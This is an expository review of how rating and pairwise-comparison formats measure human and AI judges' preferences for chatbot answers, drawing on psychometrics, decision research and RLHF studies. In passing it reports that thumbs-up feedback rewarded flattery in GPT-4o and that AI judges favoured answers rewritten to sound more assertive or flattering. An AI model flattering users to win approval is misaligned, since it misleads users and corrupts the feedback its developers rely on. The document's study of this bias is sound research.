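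Comparing how well the two formats predict other measures doesn't settle which is better. In three studies that Schulte and colleagues review, forced choice predicted other measures as well as ratings did or somewhat worse. But most studies of this kind used other rating scales as the outcome, which favours ratings because people carry their response habits from one scale to the next. When a study of workplace feedback used a forced-choice outcome instead, forced choice predicted it better, but the difference disappeared once the researchers corrected the ratings for rater bias. This suggests that a good enough statistical model can remove from ratings much of what forced choice removes.

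Bäckström and Björklund (2023) argue in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* that the two formats are equivalent. They used a computer program to turn real five-point ratings from a personality questionnaire into simulated choices. The program drew three statements about different traits, ranked them by the ratings a person had given, and broke ties at random. The researchers then counted the simulated choices to get trait scores and correlated these with the original scores.

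With 20 sets of three statements and mixed keying, the correlations for the five traits ranged from 0.73 to 0.84. They rose to 0.89 to 0.95 with 80 sets and 0.97 to 0.98 with 1,000, though nobody would complete a questionnaire that long. Without mixed keying, 80 sets gave 0.80 to 0.92. A second questionnaire, whose statements differed more in popularity, had much lower correlations without mixed keying (0.49 to 0.82), because almost any respondent will choose a popular statement over an unpopular one.

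These results show that choices can preserve nearly all the information in a set of ratings if there are enough of them and the keying is mixed. They can't show that people choose as their ratings imply, because nobody made a choice. If having to choose makes people think differently about the statements, the simulation would miss it. The study does show that choices are an expensive way to get this information. With two ratings per trait, scores correlated at 0.64 with the full questionnaire, compared with 0.44 for two sets of choices with mixed keying. (The comparison favours ratings somewhat, because the full questionnaire consists of ratings too.)

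### The dispute over how to measure values

Survey researchers have had a similar argument about whether to ask people to rate the importance of various values or to rank them. Some define a value as something a person finds desirable, which suggests a rating, while others define it as a preference for one thing over another, which suggests a ranking.

In 1980 the General Social Survey, a large American survey, randomly assigned people to rate or rank 13 qualities that parents might want in their children, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Raters scored each quality from 1 to 5, while rankers picked the three most and three least important, and then the single most and least important. *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), by Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick, compares the results, and *The Measurement of Values for Children* describes the same experiment in detail for 973 parents.

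On average, parents who ranked the qualities and parents who rated them put them in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.966. But the rankings placed individual parents along a single line, from those who valued self-direction to those who valued conformity, whereas in the ratings these were two separate dimensions. The two dimensions had a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too.

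The ranking task produces some of this opposition. Each parent's 13 ranking scores add up to the same total, so raising one means lowering another. If the scores for all the qualities have the same variance, their correlations must average −1/12, whatever the parents think. The report attributes the positive correlations among ratings to parents using different parts of the scale, but some parents may care more about all of these qualities.

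The report favours rankings, partly because education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in self-direction versus conformity when parents gave rankings, and 27% when they gave ratings. But earlier research had used rankings to identify these predictors, which may have biased the comparison towards rankings.

In *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* (1988), Krosnick and Alwin returned to the 1980 data, with a sample of 466 adults, to test whether values have the same correlations with each other and with other variables whichever format a survey uses. According to a review by Moors, Vriens and colleagues, *Two of a kind* (2016), Krosnick and Alwin could explain part of the discrepancy between formats by accounting for people who give nearly every item the same rating and for the fixed total of ranking scores. In *Rankings, ratings and the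 measurement of values* (1996), Maio, Roese and colleagues argued instead that ratings are more valid, but they too found that the formats gave similar results among people who made clear distinctions when rating.

Moors and colleagues ran a stronger test by questioning the same people twice, at least two months apart. They asked 5,492 members of a Dutch panel about 17 aspects of a job, such as good pay, job security and learning new skills. They randomly assigned 1,675 people to rank the aspects both times, 1,678 to rate them both times, and the other 2,139 to switch format, some from ranking to rating and the rest from rating to ranking. The groups that repeated a format show how much answers change even when the format stays the same. The studies comparing AI outputs had no such groups.

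Moors and colleagues used a model that sorts people into types by their relative preferences. For the ratings, the model first removed each person's general tendency to call everything important. Both formats then revealed one type that favoured the content of the work, such as responsibility and interest, and another that favoured conditions such as pay and hours. In the model's estimates from the first round of rankings, the first type would favour a job that suits one's abilities over pleasant colleagues by 2.4 to 1, while the second would favour the colleagues by 6 to 1. They conclude that a large share of people showed similar preferences whether they rated or ranked.

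The formats also had different flaws. In the ratings, one group of people hardly distinguished between the 17 aspects. The ranking task doesn't allow this, but people were more likely to choose an aspect if it came early in the list. The ratings showed no such order effect.

The two sides of the dispute were partly measuring different things. Ratings and rankings agree fairly well on what a person prefers once researchers set aside how important that person finds everything overall. Rankings can't show this overall level, and ratings mix it with how the person tends to use the scale.

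### Where the analogy with AI outputs ends

In a forced-choice personality test, people choose between statements about different traits, whereas an annotator comparing two chatbot answers judges both on the same criterion. These comparisons can't show whether one annotator likes chatbots more than another does, but that doesn't matter to the developer, who wants to learn about the answers and not the annotators.

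A closer parallel is comparative judgement, a research method in which people compare many objects on a single criterion. The meta-analysis *Comparative judgement as a research tool* describes a study in which bilingual people saw pairs of sentences mixing English and Spanish and picked the one closer to how they would speak. The researchers could then score the sentences with the Bradley–Terry model. They didn't need mixed keying, because they wanted to measure the sentences themselves.

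Fixed totals can still cause a problem between prompts. If an annotator compares every pair among four answers, the six comparisons produce six wins, whether the answers are all excellent or all terrible. A developer who uses win counts as scores and compares them across prompts is treating ipsative scores as if they were ordinary ones. This is the same problem as the missing constant for each prompt.

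The parallel with personality tests is closer when the criterion is vague. Suppose one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder, and the form asks only which is "better". The annotator must then weigh accuracy against kindness, as Jill had to weigh friends against schoolwork, so the choice depends partly on the annotator's priorities.

Job applicants judge themselves and have a reason to exaggerate, while annotators usually have no such stake in the outputs they compare. Forced choice stops a judge from giving everything top marks, but an output can still win by looking better than it is, and training then strengthens whatever made it win.

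### Position

In a comparison, one answer has to come first, and raters may favour it for that reason. *CurmElo*, a paper on a forced-choice method for producing preference rankings, cites evidence that raters don't always consider both options. A rater who finds the first answer acceptable may barely read the second.

Adding a constant π to the Bradley–Terry formula represents this bias:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(θ_first − θ_second + π)

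If π = 0.4, judges choose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If A is better than B by 0.6, they choose A 73% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. An analyst who always showed A second would estimate a gap of only 0.2. Showing each order half the time gives an average of 64%, very close to an unbiased judge's 65%. Randomizing the order removes most of the bias from the average, but not from individual labels.

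A rater who scores one answer at a time can't favour an answer for being on the left, although earlier answers can still affect the score.

### Near-ties

When two answers are almost equally good, a judge who must pick one may choose at random, which only adds noise. But if every judge notices the same trivial feature and chooses by it, the choices will look like a strong preference.

This can happen because the Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a gap from how consistently people choose. Suppose annotators prefer the more confident of two equally accurate answers 88% of the time, because the difference in tone is obvious. They prefer a correct answer to one with a subtle error only 62% of the time, because most of them miss the error. The model assigns a gap of 2.0 to the tone and 0.5 to the error, even if the annotators would care far more about the error once they saw it. Ratings don't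 help people notice errors, but they let an annotator show that the difference in tone is worth half a point at most.

A tie option helps only if judges use it. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four AI judges pairs of answers that followed all of the same formatting instructions. They told the judges to assess only how well each answer followed those instructions, so the correct verdict was always a tie. When the judges scored the answers separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although the prompt offered that option.

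Comparisons can also contradict each other in a way that scores can't. In another of the paper's tests, after preferring A to B and B to C, two Llama 3 models failed to prefer A to C in 8% and 11% of cases. Such contradictions can occur even if each answer has a single underlying value. If three answers were equally good and a judge chose at random, the third choice would contradict the first two half the time.

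### Distracting features

Tripathi and colleagues' main experiment tested whether irrelevant features influence comparisons more than ratings. The judges were all AI models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, which are much weaker than the best models of 2026. They first judged pairs of existing chatbot answers. The researchers then told another model, o3-mini, to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts, and the judges evaluated each pair again. The rewritten answer overtook the original winner about 35% of the time when the judges compared the two directly, but only about 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately.

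Some of these reversals may not be due to distraction. The three styles are quite different, yet they reversed nearly the same share of comparisons (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), which suggests that rewriting an answer in any style could have had much the same effect. Many of the answers came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B, so o3-mini may have made them clearer while changing the tone. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite by the same model, which would have shown how many verdicts change without an added distractor.

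The gap between 35% and 9% could also appear if the judges were equally biased in both formats. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.2 to an answer's value in both formats, and the judge makes no random errors. When comparing two otherwise equal answers, the judge will always choose the assertive one. On a rating scale with thresholds 1.5 apart, the extra 0.2 lifts an answer into the next category about 13% of the time, and otherwise the scores tie. The bias would still raise the average score of assertive answers by 0.13 points, so a reward model trained on enough ratings could learn it too.

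Another of the paper's experiments is harder to explain this way. One answer followed three formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or all three. Without distractors, the judges generally identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the other broke several instructions. The researchers then made only the worse answer more assertive. The two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, but remained about as accurate at scoring. If assertiveness had helped the worse answer as much in ratings as in comparisons, accuracy should have fallen in both. Tone therefore seems to have influenced these judges more in comparisons than in ratings.

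The task may have helped the ratings, since a judge can check formatting instructions one by one without seeing another answer. Scores might be less stable when judges rate how insightful an essay is, because they have no such checklist.

The effect could distort public rankings of chatbots. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models by their answers, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive without intending to improve their content. These models climbed sharply when ranked by pairwise comparisons but moved less when ranked by scores.

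People may react differently from these AI judges. The human studies by Bansal and colleagues and in *JudgmentBench* give conflicting evidence on whether length sways comparisons. A human version of this experiment would need to rewrite the same answers in a new style and have the same people judge them in both formats, which neither study did.

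## Whether seeing two outputs together changes what people value

A comparison asks a different question from a rating and puts a second output on the screen. Either change could alter how much people care about accuracy, tone or length. If so, people value the same output differently in the two formats, and the third premise of pooling fails. Decision researchers have studied both changes since the late 1960s, mostly with bets and consumer goods. They call it a preference reversal when the way of asking changes which option people favour.

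### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

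If the choices and the prices both reflected a single value, the students should usually have asked a higher price for the bet they had chosen. They chose the safe bet about half the time, yet they asked more for the long shot in 88% of cases. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Noise doesn't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student has one true preference but makes errors at different rates when choosing and pricing. If p is the chance that a student truly prefers the safe bet, fitting the data would require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5. At that value, the model implies that reversals in the two directions are equally common, but students chose the safe bet and asked more for the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

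In a smaller experiment with real winnings, 14 students answered everything three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student, who chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His answers were steady within each format but contradicted each other between formats, a pattern that can be revealed by asking the same people twice in both formats. At his last prices, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer with neither bet. The experimenters questioned eleven of the students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this trick, and two refused.

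In another experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, more students offered a higher price for the long shot when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but the relative size of the prize had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03). Differences in the possible loss affected choices but not prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. They found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

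Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mostly on the probabilities, while prices depended mostly on the payoffs. Ratings and comparisons of bets may therefore well agree. The later explanation, the compatibility principle, is that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. For annotators, this would make the wording of the scale important. A scale from "incorrect" to "correct" might draw more attention to errors than one from "terrible" to "excellent".

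The students also saw the bets in pairs when they chose and singly when they priced, so the question and the display changed together. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* varied them separately and found evidence that the display caused the reversal. In both choosing and pricing, people preferred the riskier bets when they considered bets one at a time and the safer ones when they considered them in pairs.

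### Changing the question while both options stay in view

Other experiments kept the display the same and still found reversals. The best known are in Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one example, retold in Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues' 1999 review *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, two people apply for a job as a production engineer. Candidate A scores 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, while Candidate B scores 78 and 91. Most people who were asked to choose between them chose A.

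Other people saw the same table with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the candidates equally good. Suppose the missing number is B's human-relations score and someone writes 85. The real B has 91, so that answer implies that B is the better candidate. People's answers typically implied a preference for B. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the most important attribute, here technical skill, gets more weight in a choice than in this matching task. They called this dependence on the task contingent weighting.

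Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people leaned towards the option with the better score on the most important attribute when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one. They did so less when they matched options or gave them a monetary value, and rating-scale judgments fell in between. This suggests that people using a form that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" weight attributes as they do in a plain choice.

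A 1997 study by Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson comes closest to the contrast between ratings and comparisons. Everyone saw several products at once. People who had to choose one favoured cheaper, lower-quality products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while people who rated how likely they were to buy each one favoured better, more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Nowlis and Simonson suggest that people give more weight to attributes that are easy to compare, like price, when choosing, and to attributes that are more meaningful on their own, like brand, when rating. If annotators behave the same way, their choices between two chatbot answers could depend more than their ratings on features they can compare quickly, such as length or the number of examples.

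Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) dispute contingent weighting because their data on gambles did not fit it. They think that people combine the attributes by a different rule in each task, for instance by adding where they had multiplied. The order of the options can change under either account, but if Mellers and colleagues are right, an analyst who estimates new weights for each format will still have the wrong model.

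### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, changed the display and kept the question the same. He asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and others saw only one, and all of them said how much they would pay. Their average prices were as follows:

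| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |

The $4 gap in the first row could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change from one row to the other almost certainly isn't.

Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. Students who saw only one dictionary judged it by its cover. When they saw both, they could compare the numbers of entries, so they gave that attribute more weight. According to this evaluability hypothesis, attributes that are hard to judge alone gain weight when people see options side by side.

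Ratings can miss large differences for the same reason. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score, between 1,100 and 1,400, from an unfamiliar foreign exam. Without further information, students gave an applicant with 1,100 an average rating of 5.1 and one with 1,400 an average of 5.8. When students knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

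The same kind of information can remove a reversal. In another of Hsee's experiments, one CD player had less distortion and the other held more discs. Students who saw only one player offered $212 if it was the one with less distortion and $256 if it was the one that held more discs. Those who saw both offered $228 and $204, respectively. Hsee then told other students the range of distortion among players on the market. Those who saw only one player now offered $222 for less distortion and $177 for more discs. Those who saw both offered nearly the same amounts, $222 and $186.

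Similarly, a rater who doesn't follow South African politics may accept "Jacob Zuma" as a good answer to the question about South Africa's president. If a second answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, the rater knows that at least one of the two is wrong and has a reason to check. The rater may care about accuracy as much as before but now have more information for judging it.

Hsee and colleagues regard judging alone and judging together as two ends of a continuum, since people who see options one after another remember the earlier ones. An annotator who has scored 300 answers has some idea of how long and how polite answers usually are. The effect should therefore be weaker in annotation than among students who each priced a single dictionary. But experience with other prompts doesn't give a rater the facts needed to check a particular answer, such as who the president is.

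### How well these results hold up

In the most surprising reversals, people who see the options separately prefer one that is worse in every way that matters. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one serving of ice cream would pay more for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup than for 8 ounces in a partly filled large cup, but people who saw both would not. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist John List in which people who saw only one set of baseball cards valued ten good cards more highly than the same ten plus three poorer ones. People who rate chatbot answers one at a time might likewise give an answer with ten good suggestions a lower score if it also included three weak ones.

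Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's 1998 experiments with 403 people. A 2025 conference talk at SIPS, a society for improving psychological research, lists results for three of the studies. In all three, people who saw only the lesser option valued it more than other people valued the larger option when they saw only that one. The original effects were 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 standard deviations, and the new ones were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76. People who saw both options did not favour the larger one as clearly as theory and common sense would suggest, so that half of the reversal was weaker.

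Most of these experiments used prices, which may understate the problem for comparisons. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less*, argue that a question about money makes people think of outside standards, such as what similar goods cost in shops, so the other options on display affect the prices people give less than they affect their choices. A rating scale whose steps refer to clear outside standards might similarly make annotators' ratings depend less on the other outputs shown.

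Experiments with dictionaries and microwaves can't establish how large the effect is for chatbot answers. In Bansal and colleagues' study, a rambling story was rated lower than the alternative but won when the two were compared directly. This could happen if the format changes how much weight people give each quality, but the example is only one pair.

### Why rescaling cannot repair a change of weights

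We can write an output's value as a weighted sum of its attributes, with weights that depend on the format f:

θ(x, f) = w1(f) × a1(x) + w2(f) × a2(x) + …

Here a1(x) might be the accuracy of output x and a2(x) its fluency. Premise 3 requires the weights to be in the same proportion in both formats. Suppose instead that people give accuracy a weight of 0.3 and fluency 0.7 when they judge an output alone, but give accuracy 0.7 and fluency 0.3 when they see two outputs together.

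| Output | Accuracy | Fluency | Value alone | Value side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

B gets the higher ratings but A wins the comparison, even without noise. Rescaling the ratings can correct for some response styles but not for this reversal, because any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores keeps B's 0.71 above A's 0.62.

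The two formats can disagree only when one output is more accurate and the other is more fluent. An output that leads on both attributes wins in either format under any positive weights. Otherwise, the result depends on the ratio of the accuracy lead to the fluency lead. With these weights, the more accurate output wins side by side if the ratio is at least 0.43, but it needs a ratio of at least 2.33 to win when people judge the outputs alone. The formats disagree about every pair between those limits, including the one in this example, where the ratio is 0.4 to 0.3, or 1.33.

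The problem can therefore go unnoticed in some datasets. If accuracy and fluency vary equally and independently across outputs, the two sets of values correlate at 0.72. If accuracy and fluency correlate at 0.8, because strong models are good at both and weak models at neither, the correlation between the two sets of values rises to 0.97. A developer could see near-perfect agreement on such outputs and still find that the formats give different results for two answers from equally strong models, one more accurate and the other more fluent.

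Pooling ratings and comparisons produces weights between those each format gives alone. If the two count equally, accuracy and fluency each get 0.5 and A wins, 0.70 to 0.65. If ratings supply three quarters of the weight, accuracy gets 0.4 and B wins, 0.68 to 0.66. The winner therefore depends on how much of each kind of data the developer happened to collect.

The remedy depends on why the weights differ. Raters might use the side-by-side weights, 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for fluency, in both formats but miss most errors when they see only one answer. If they detect only 18% of any difference in accuracy, its effective weight falls to 0.7 × 0.18, or about 0.13, against 0.3 for fluency, which is roughly the same ratio as 0.3 to 0.7. Better information would fix this, as it did for the CD players, so a developer could give raters a reference answer or the result of a fact check. It would not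 fix a shift like the one between choosing and rating microwaves, where everyone already saw every product. To measure either shift, a developer needs judgments of the same outputs in both formats and separate measurements of the outputs' attributes.

### Whether there is a settled preference to measure

The discussion so far has assumed that each format has its own definite weights. Some psychologists go further and argue that people often have no preference until someone asks, and then assemble one from whatever comes to mind. They call this a constructed preference. A related idea from political science is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway. Philip Converse proposed it in 1964 after finding that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers to the same questions.

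In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to human feedback on AI. They searched PRISM for cases in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. One person wrote "Hello", received a friendly offer of help, and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

The paper classifies 44 such cases by the possible cause of the difference. It labels 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting, because the researchers could think of no preference that would explain the scores. Another 14 are constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as balanced or as evasive. Four are measurement artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated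 the user's message. The researchers regard only the last case, scores of 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement, as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, as the researchers acknowledge. They kept a case only if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which excluded everyone who scored a greeting consistently. The labels also depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly care about. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were labeled non-attitudes, a result the definition almost guarantees.

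Some of the cases also have a simpler explanation. PRISM's users began each conversation by scoring replies from up to four models side by side. The same greeting may have looked poor if it appeared beside a warmer one, or excellent if it appeared beside a broken one. The user's rating would then have depended on what else was shown, as it did for Hsee's students, and the score of 10 would be meaningful in that context.

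The paper's broader count of inconsistency has a similar weakness. In 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM, the same person gave the two items scores at least 15 points apart. But in 70 of those pairs, the prompt was the same and the replies were different, so different scores may have been reasonable.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied harm judgments using PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers regard three pairs of these prompts as the same request in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

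In the paper, removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different definition of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the variation in each person's scores within a theme with the variation in a random selection of that person's scores. Someone who scores a worried parent's question about child safety near 0 and a request for grooming tactics near 100 would count as inconsistent, although both judgments are sensible.

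The flips also come from simulated panels of only five people, whose majority can easily change on a borderline prompt. According to an appendix, 17 prompts flipped when the panels came from the more consistent half of the annotators and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11%, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Some prompts would also flip if the annotators were split at random, but the paper doesn't include that count.

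A firmer result is that people with more variable scores also gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average. Removing these people would make the labels stricter, but it would make the labels more accurate only if the variation came from carelessness rather than discernment.

### What a better model of noise can absorb

Ghafouri and colleagues themselves describe how defenders of current practice can reply. Random-utility models, such as Bradley–Terry, allow people's answers to vary from one occasion to the next. On this view, someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a developer can train on. More elaborate models can give each annotator and each item its own level of noise.

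Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences but object that such models treat every kind of variation alike. An answer from someone with no opinion contains no information about values, while one that depends on the wording contains some, as long as the wording stays the same. If the variation leans in one direction, as in PluriHarms, averaging won't remove it.

The defenders seem right about non-attitudes. If people score greetings at random, a model with a separate noise level for each item can learn to give those scores almost no weight, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend doing by hand. The model needs some people to repeat judgments, because otherwise it can't distinguish random answers from disagreement between people. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget.

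Extra noise can't represent a shift in weights, however. The 75% in the random-utility example is an average over the contexts the developer sampled. If all of them were side-by-side comparisons, the average is weak evidence of how people would rate A and B alone. Repeating a question in the same format won't reveal the shift either. The student chose the safe bet three times and asked more for the long shot three times. He may have constructed his preference, but he did so the same way each time, so he would have passed a consistency check within each format.

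### Which format suits a user who sees one answer

Chatbot users normally see a single answer, which is an argument for ratings. Hsee and colleagues point out that people tend to choose by comparing options and then live with only one. In their example, a shopper hears two loudspeakers side by side and buys the ugly one because it sounds slightly better. At home, with no other speaker to compare it with, the shopper no longer notices the better sound but sees the ugly box every day.

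In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) found that people who saw several outcomes together, such as selling 80 or 160 copies of a book, predicted a bigger difference in happiness than people who each considered one outcome. A 2021 replication by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues confirmed this for differences in quantity, though its overall results were mixed. Similarly, annotators who compare two answers may reward a fourth example or a slightly warmer opening, even though a user who saw only one answer wouldn't notice its absence.

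But a user's satisfaction isn't all that matters. If an answer about medicines leaves out a dangerous interaction, the user is worse off whether or not they notice. Raters who see that answer alone may not notice either, but a second answer that mentions the interaction would alert them. Hsee and colleagues therefore think judging options together is probably better for finding the most valuable one, while judging them alone may be better for predicting how people will experience an option. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether either way of judging is reliable and says the experiments don't settle it.

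A thumbs-up in the middle of a conversation is the judgment closest to the user's own experience, so it is poor at catching errors the user can't see. It can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Paid raters can score one answer at a time with a fact check beside it, so they see a single answer, as the user does, but can also spot hidden errors. If their scores then agree with the comparisons, the original disagreement probably came from a difference in information. If the two still differ over something like warmth or length, the developer has to decide how much weight to give that quality, because collecting more judgments in either format won't settle the question.

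## Testing whether the measurement holds across raters and formats

Premise 4 of the argument for pooling is that ratings and comparisons relate to the latent value in the same way across raters and kinds of output. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance and have a standard method for testing it across groups of people. Researchers can adapt this method to compare two formats.

### Four levels of invariance

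A measure is invariant if the answers depend on the latent value and on chance, but not on which group gave them. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, cite a definition that William Meredith published in 1993. In slightly simplified notation, it is

F(x | η, group) = F(x | η)

where F is the distribution of the answers x, and η is the factor analyst's letter for the latent value θ. In words, once we know an output's latent value, knowing who judged it doesn't help us predict its score.

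Psychologists usually test this with one equation for each item:

x = ν + λη + ε

For AI outputs, an item could be a criterion such as accuracy or clarity, and x would be the score an output gets on it. The intercept ν is the average score of an output whose latent value is zero, the loading λ is how many points the score rises for each unit of latent value, and ε is random error. A group of raters that scores harshly has a lower ν, and a group that spreads its scores widely has a higher λ.

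| Level | What must be the same in every group | What an analyst may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which latent value | Only the general structure, not the numbers |
| Metric (weak) | Also the loadings λ | Gaps between outputs, and correlations with other measures |
| Scalar (strong) | Also the intercepts ν | Average scores of outputs that different groups judged |
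| Strict | Also the variance of ε | The spread of scores, as a sign of how much latent values vary |

If one group has ν = 4 and another has ν = 3, and both have λ = 1, metric invariance holds but scalar invariance fails. An answer with η = 1 gets an average score of 5 from the first group and 4 from the second, but two answers that differ by half a unit in η differ by half a point in both groups. A developer could pool these score differences across groups, but not the raw scores. If the second group's λ were 0.5, its score differences would also be half as large.

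Meredith considered strict invariance necessary, while many other researchers accept metric and scalar invariance. Developers don't seem to need strict invariance to pool data, because unequal random error only requires giving the noisier group less weight.

Repeating the judgments can't replace these tests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will pass any consistency check.

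### How researchers test each level

The usual tool is a multi-group factor model. The analyst first fits it to all the groups at once, letting every parameter differ between them, and then refits it with equal loadings across groups, then with equal intercepts as well, and finally with equal error variances too. Each model restricts the one before, so it can't fit better, and the analyst checks how much worse it fits.

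A chi-square difference test checks whether the loss of fit is larger than chance would produce. In large samples, it detects differences too small to matter, so researchers also use two fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's misfit with that of a model in which the items are unrelated, with 1 as a perfect score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and lower is better. Under a common rule, a level holds if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

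*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) applied this rule to a questionnaire, comparing students by gender, family education and field of study. CFI never changed by more than 0.002, so the paper concluded that scalar invariance held. But before any parameters were made equal across groups, the models' CFI was only about 0.90, which the paper describes as borderline. A model with mediocre fit can pass every step because the rule only covers changes in fit.

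The criteria can also disagree. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) tested a 26-item questionnaire in several languages with 927 people. Equal intercepts raised chi-square by 284 for 46 restrictions, far more than chance would, yet the reported CFI stayed at 0.906. The paper went by chi-square and rejected scalar invariance. (The unchanged CFI may be a slip. The reported chi-squares imply a drop of about 0.011, just over the usual limit.)

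When full invariance fails, an analyst can let a few parameters differ and keep the rest equal, which gives partial invariance. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) had to free five intercepts to compare countries and one to compare income groups. It could still compare the groups' average latent values, which requires only two equal intercepts per latent variable, but not their average raw scores. However, the remaining intercepts may have shifted together, which can't be detected from the data.

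Scores from 1 to 7 are ordered categories, and a linear model fits them poorly near the ends of the scale. Ordinal versions of the test therefore use thresholds, as the graded response model does, and scalar invariance then requires equal loadings and thresholds. Researchers have used invariance tests on annotators. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), for example, grouped hate speech annotators by personality and tested all four levels of invariance.

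### When response styles cause the failure

An invariance test can fail because two groups have different response styles, even if they understand the criterion in the same way. Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with simulated students in *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles*. They based their model on American and Hong Kong students' answers to four questions about their ability in mathematics, each on a four-point scale. The simulated answers initially met strict invariance exactly. The researchers then gave some of the "American" students an extreme style, changing every 2 to a 1 and every 3 to a 4, and gave some of the "Hong Kong" students the opposite style. They created 1,000 datasets for each condition, with 3,000 students per group.

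The chi-square difference test never rejected scalar invariance when response styles were absent. It rejected scalar invariance in 7% of the datasets when the styles affected 10% of each group, and in 74% when they affected 20%. It rejected strict invariance in every dataset once 10% of each group was affected. CFI, however, averaged at least 0.99 in every condition, even with 40% of each group affected, so an analyst who relied on it would not have detected the problem.

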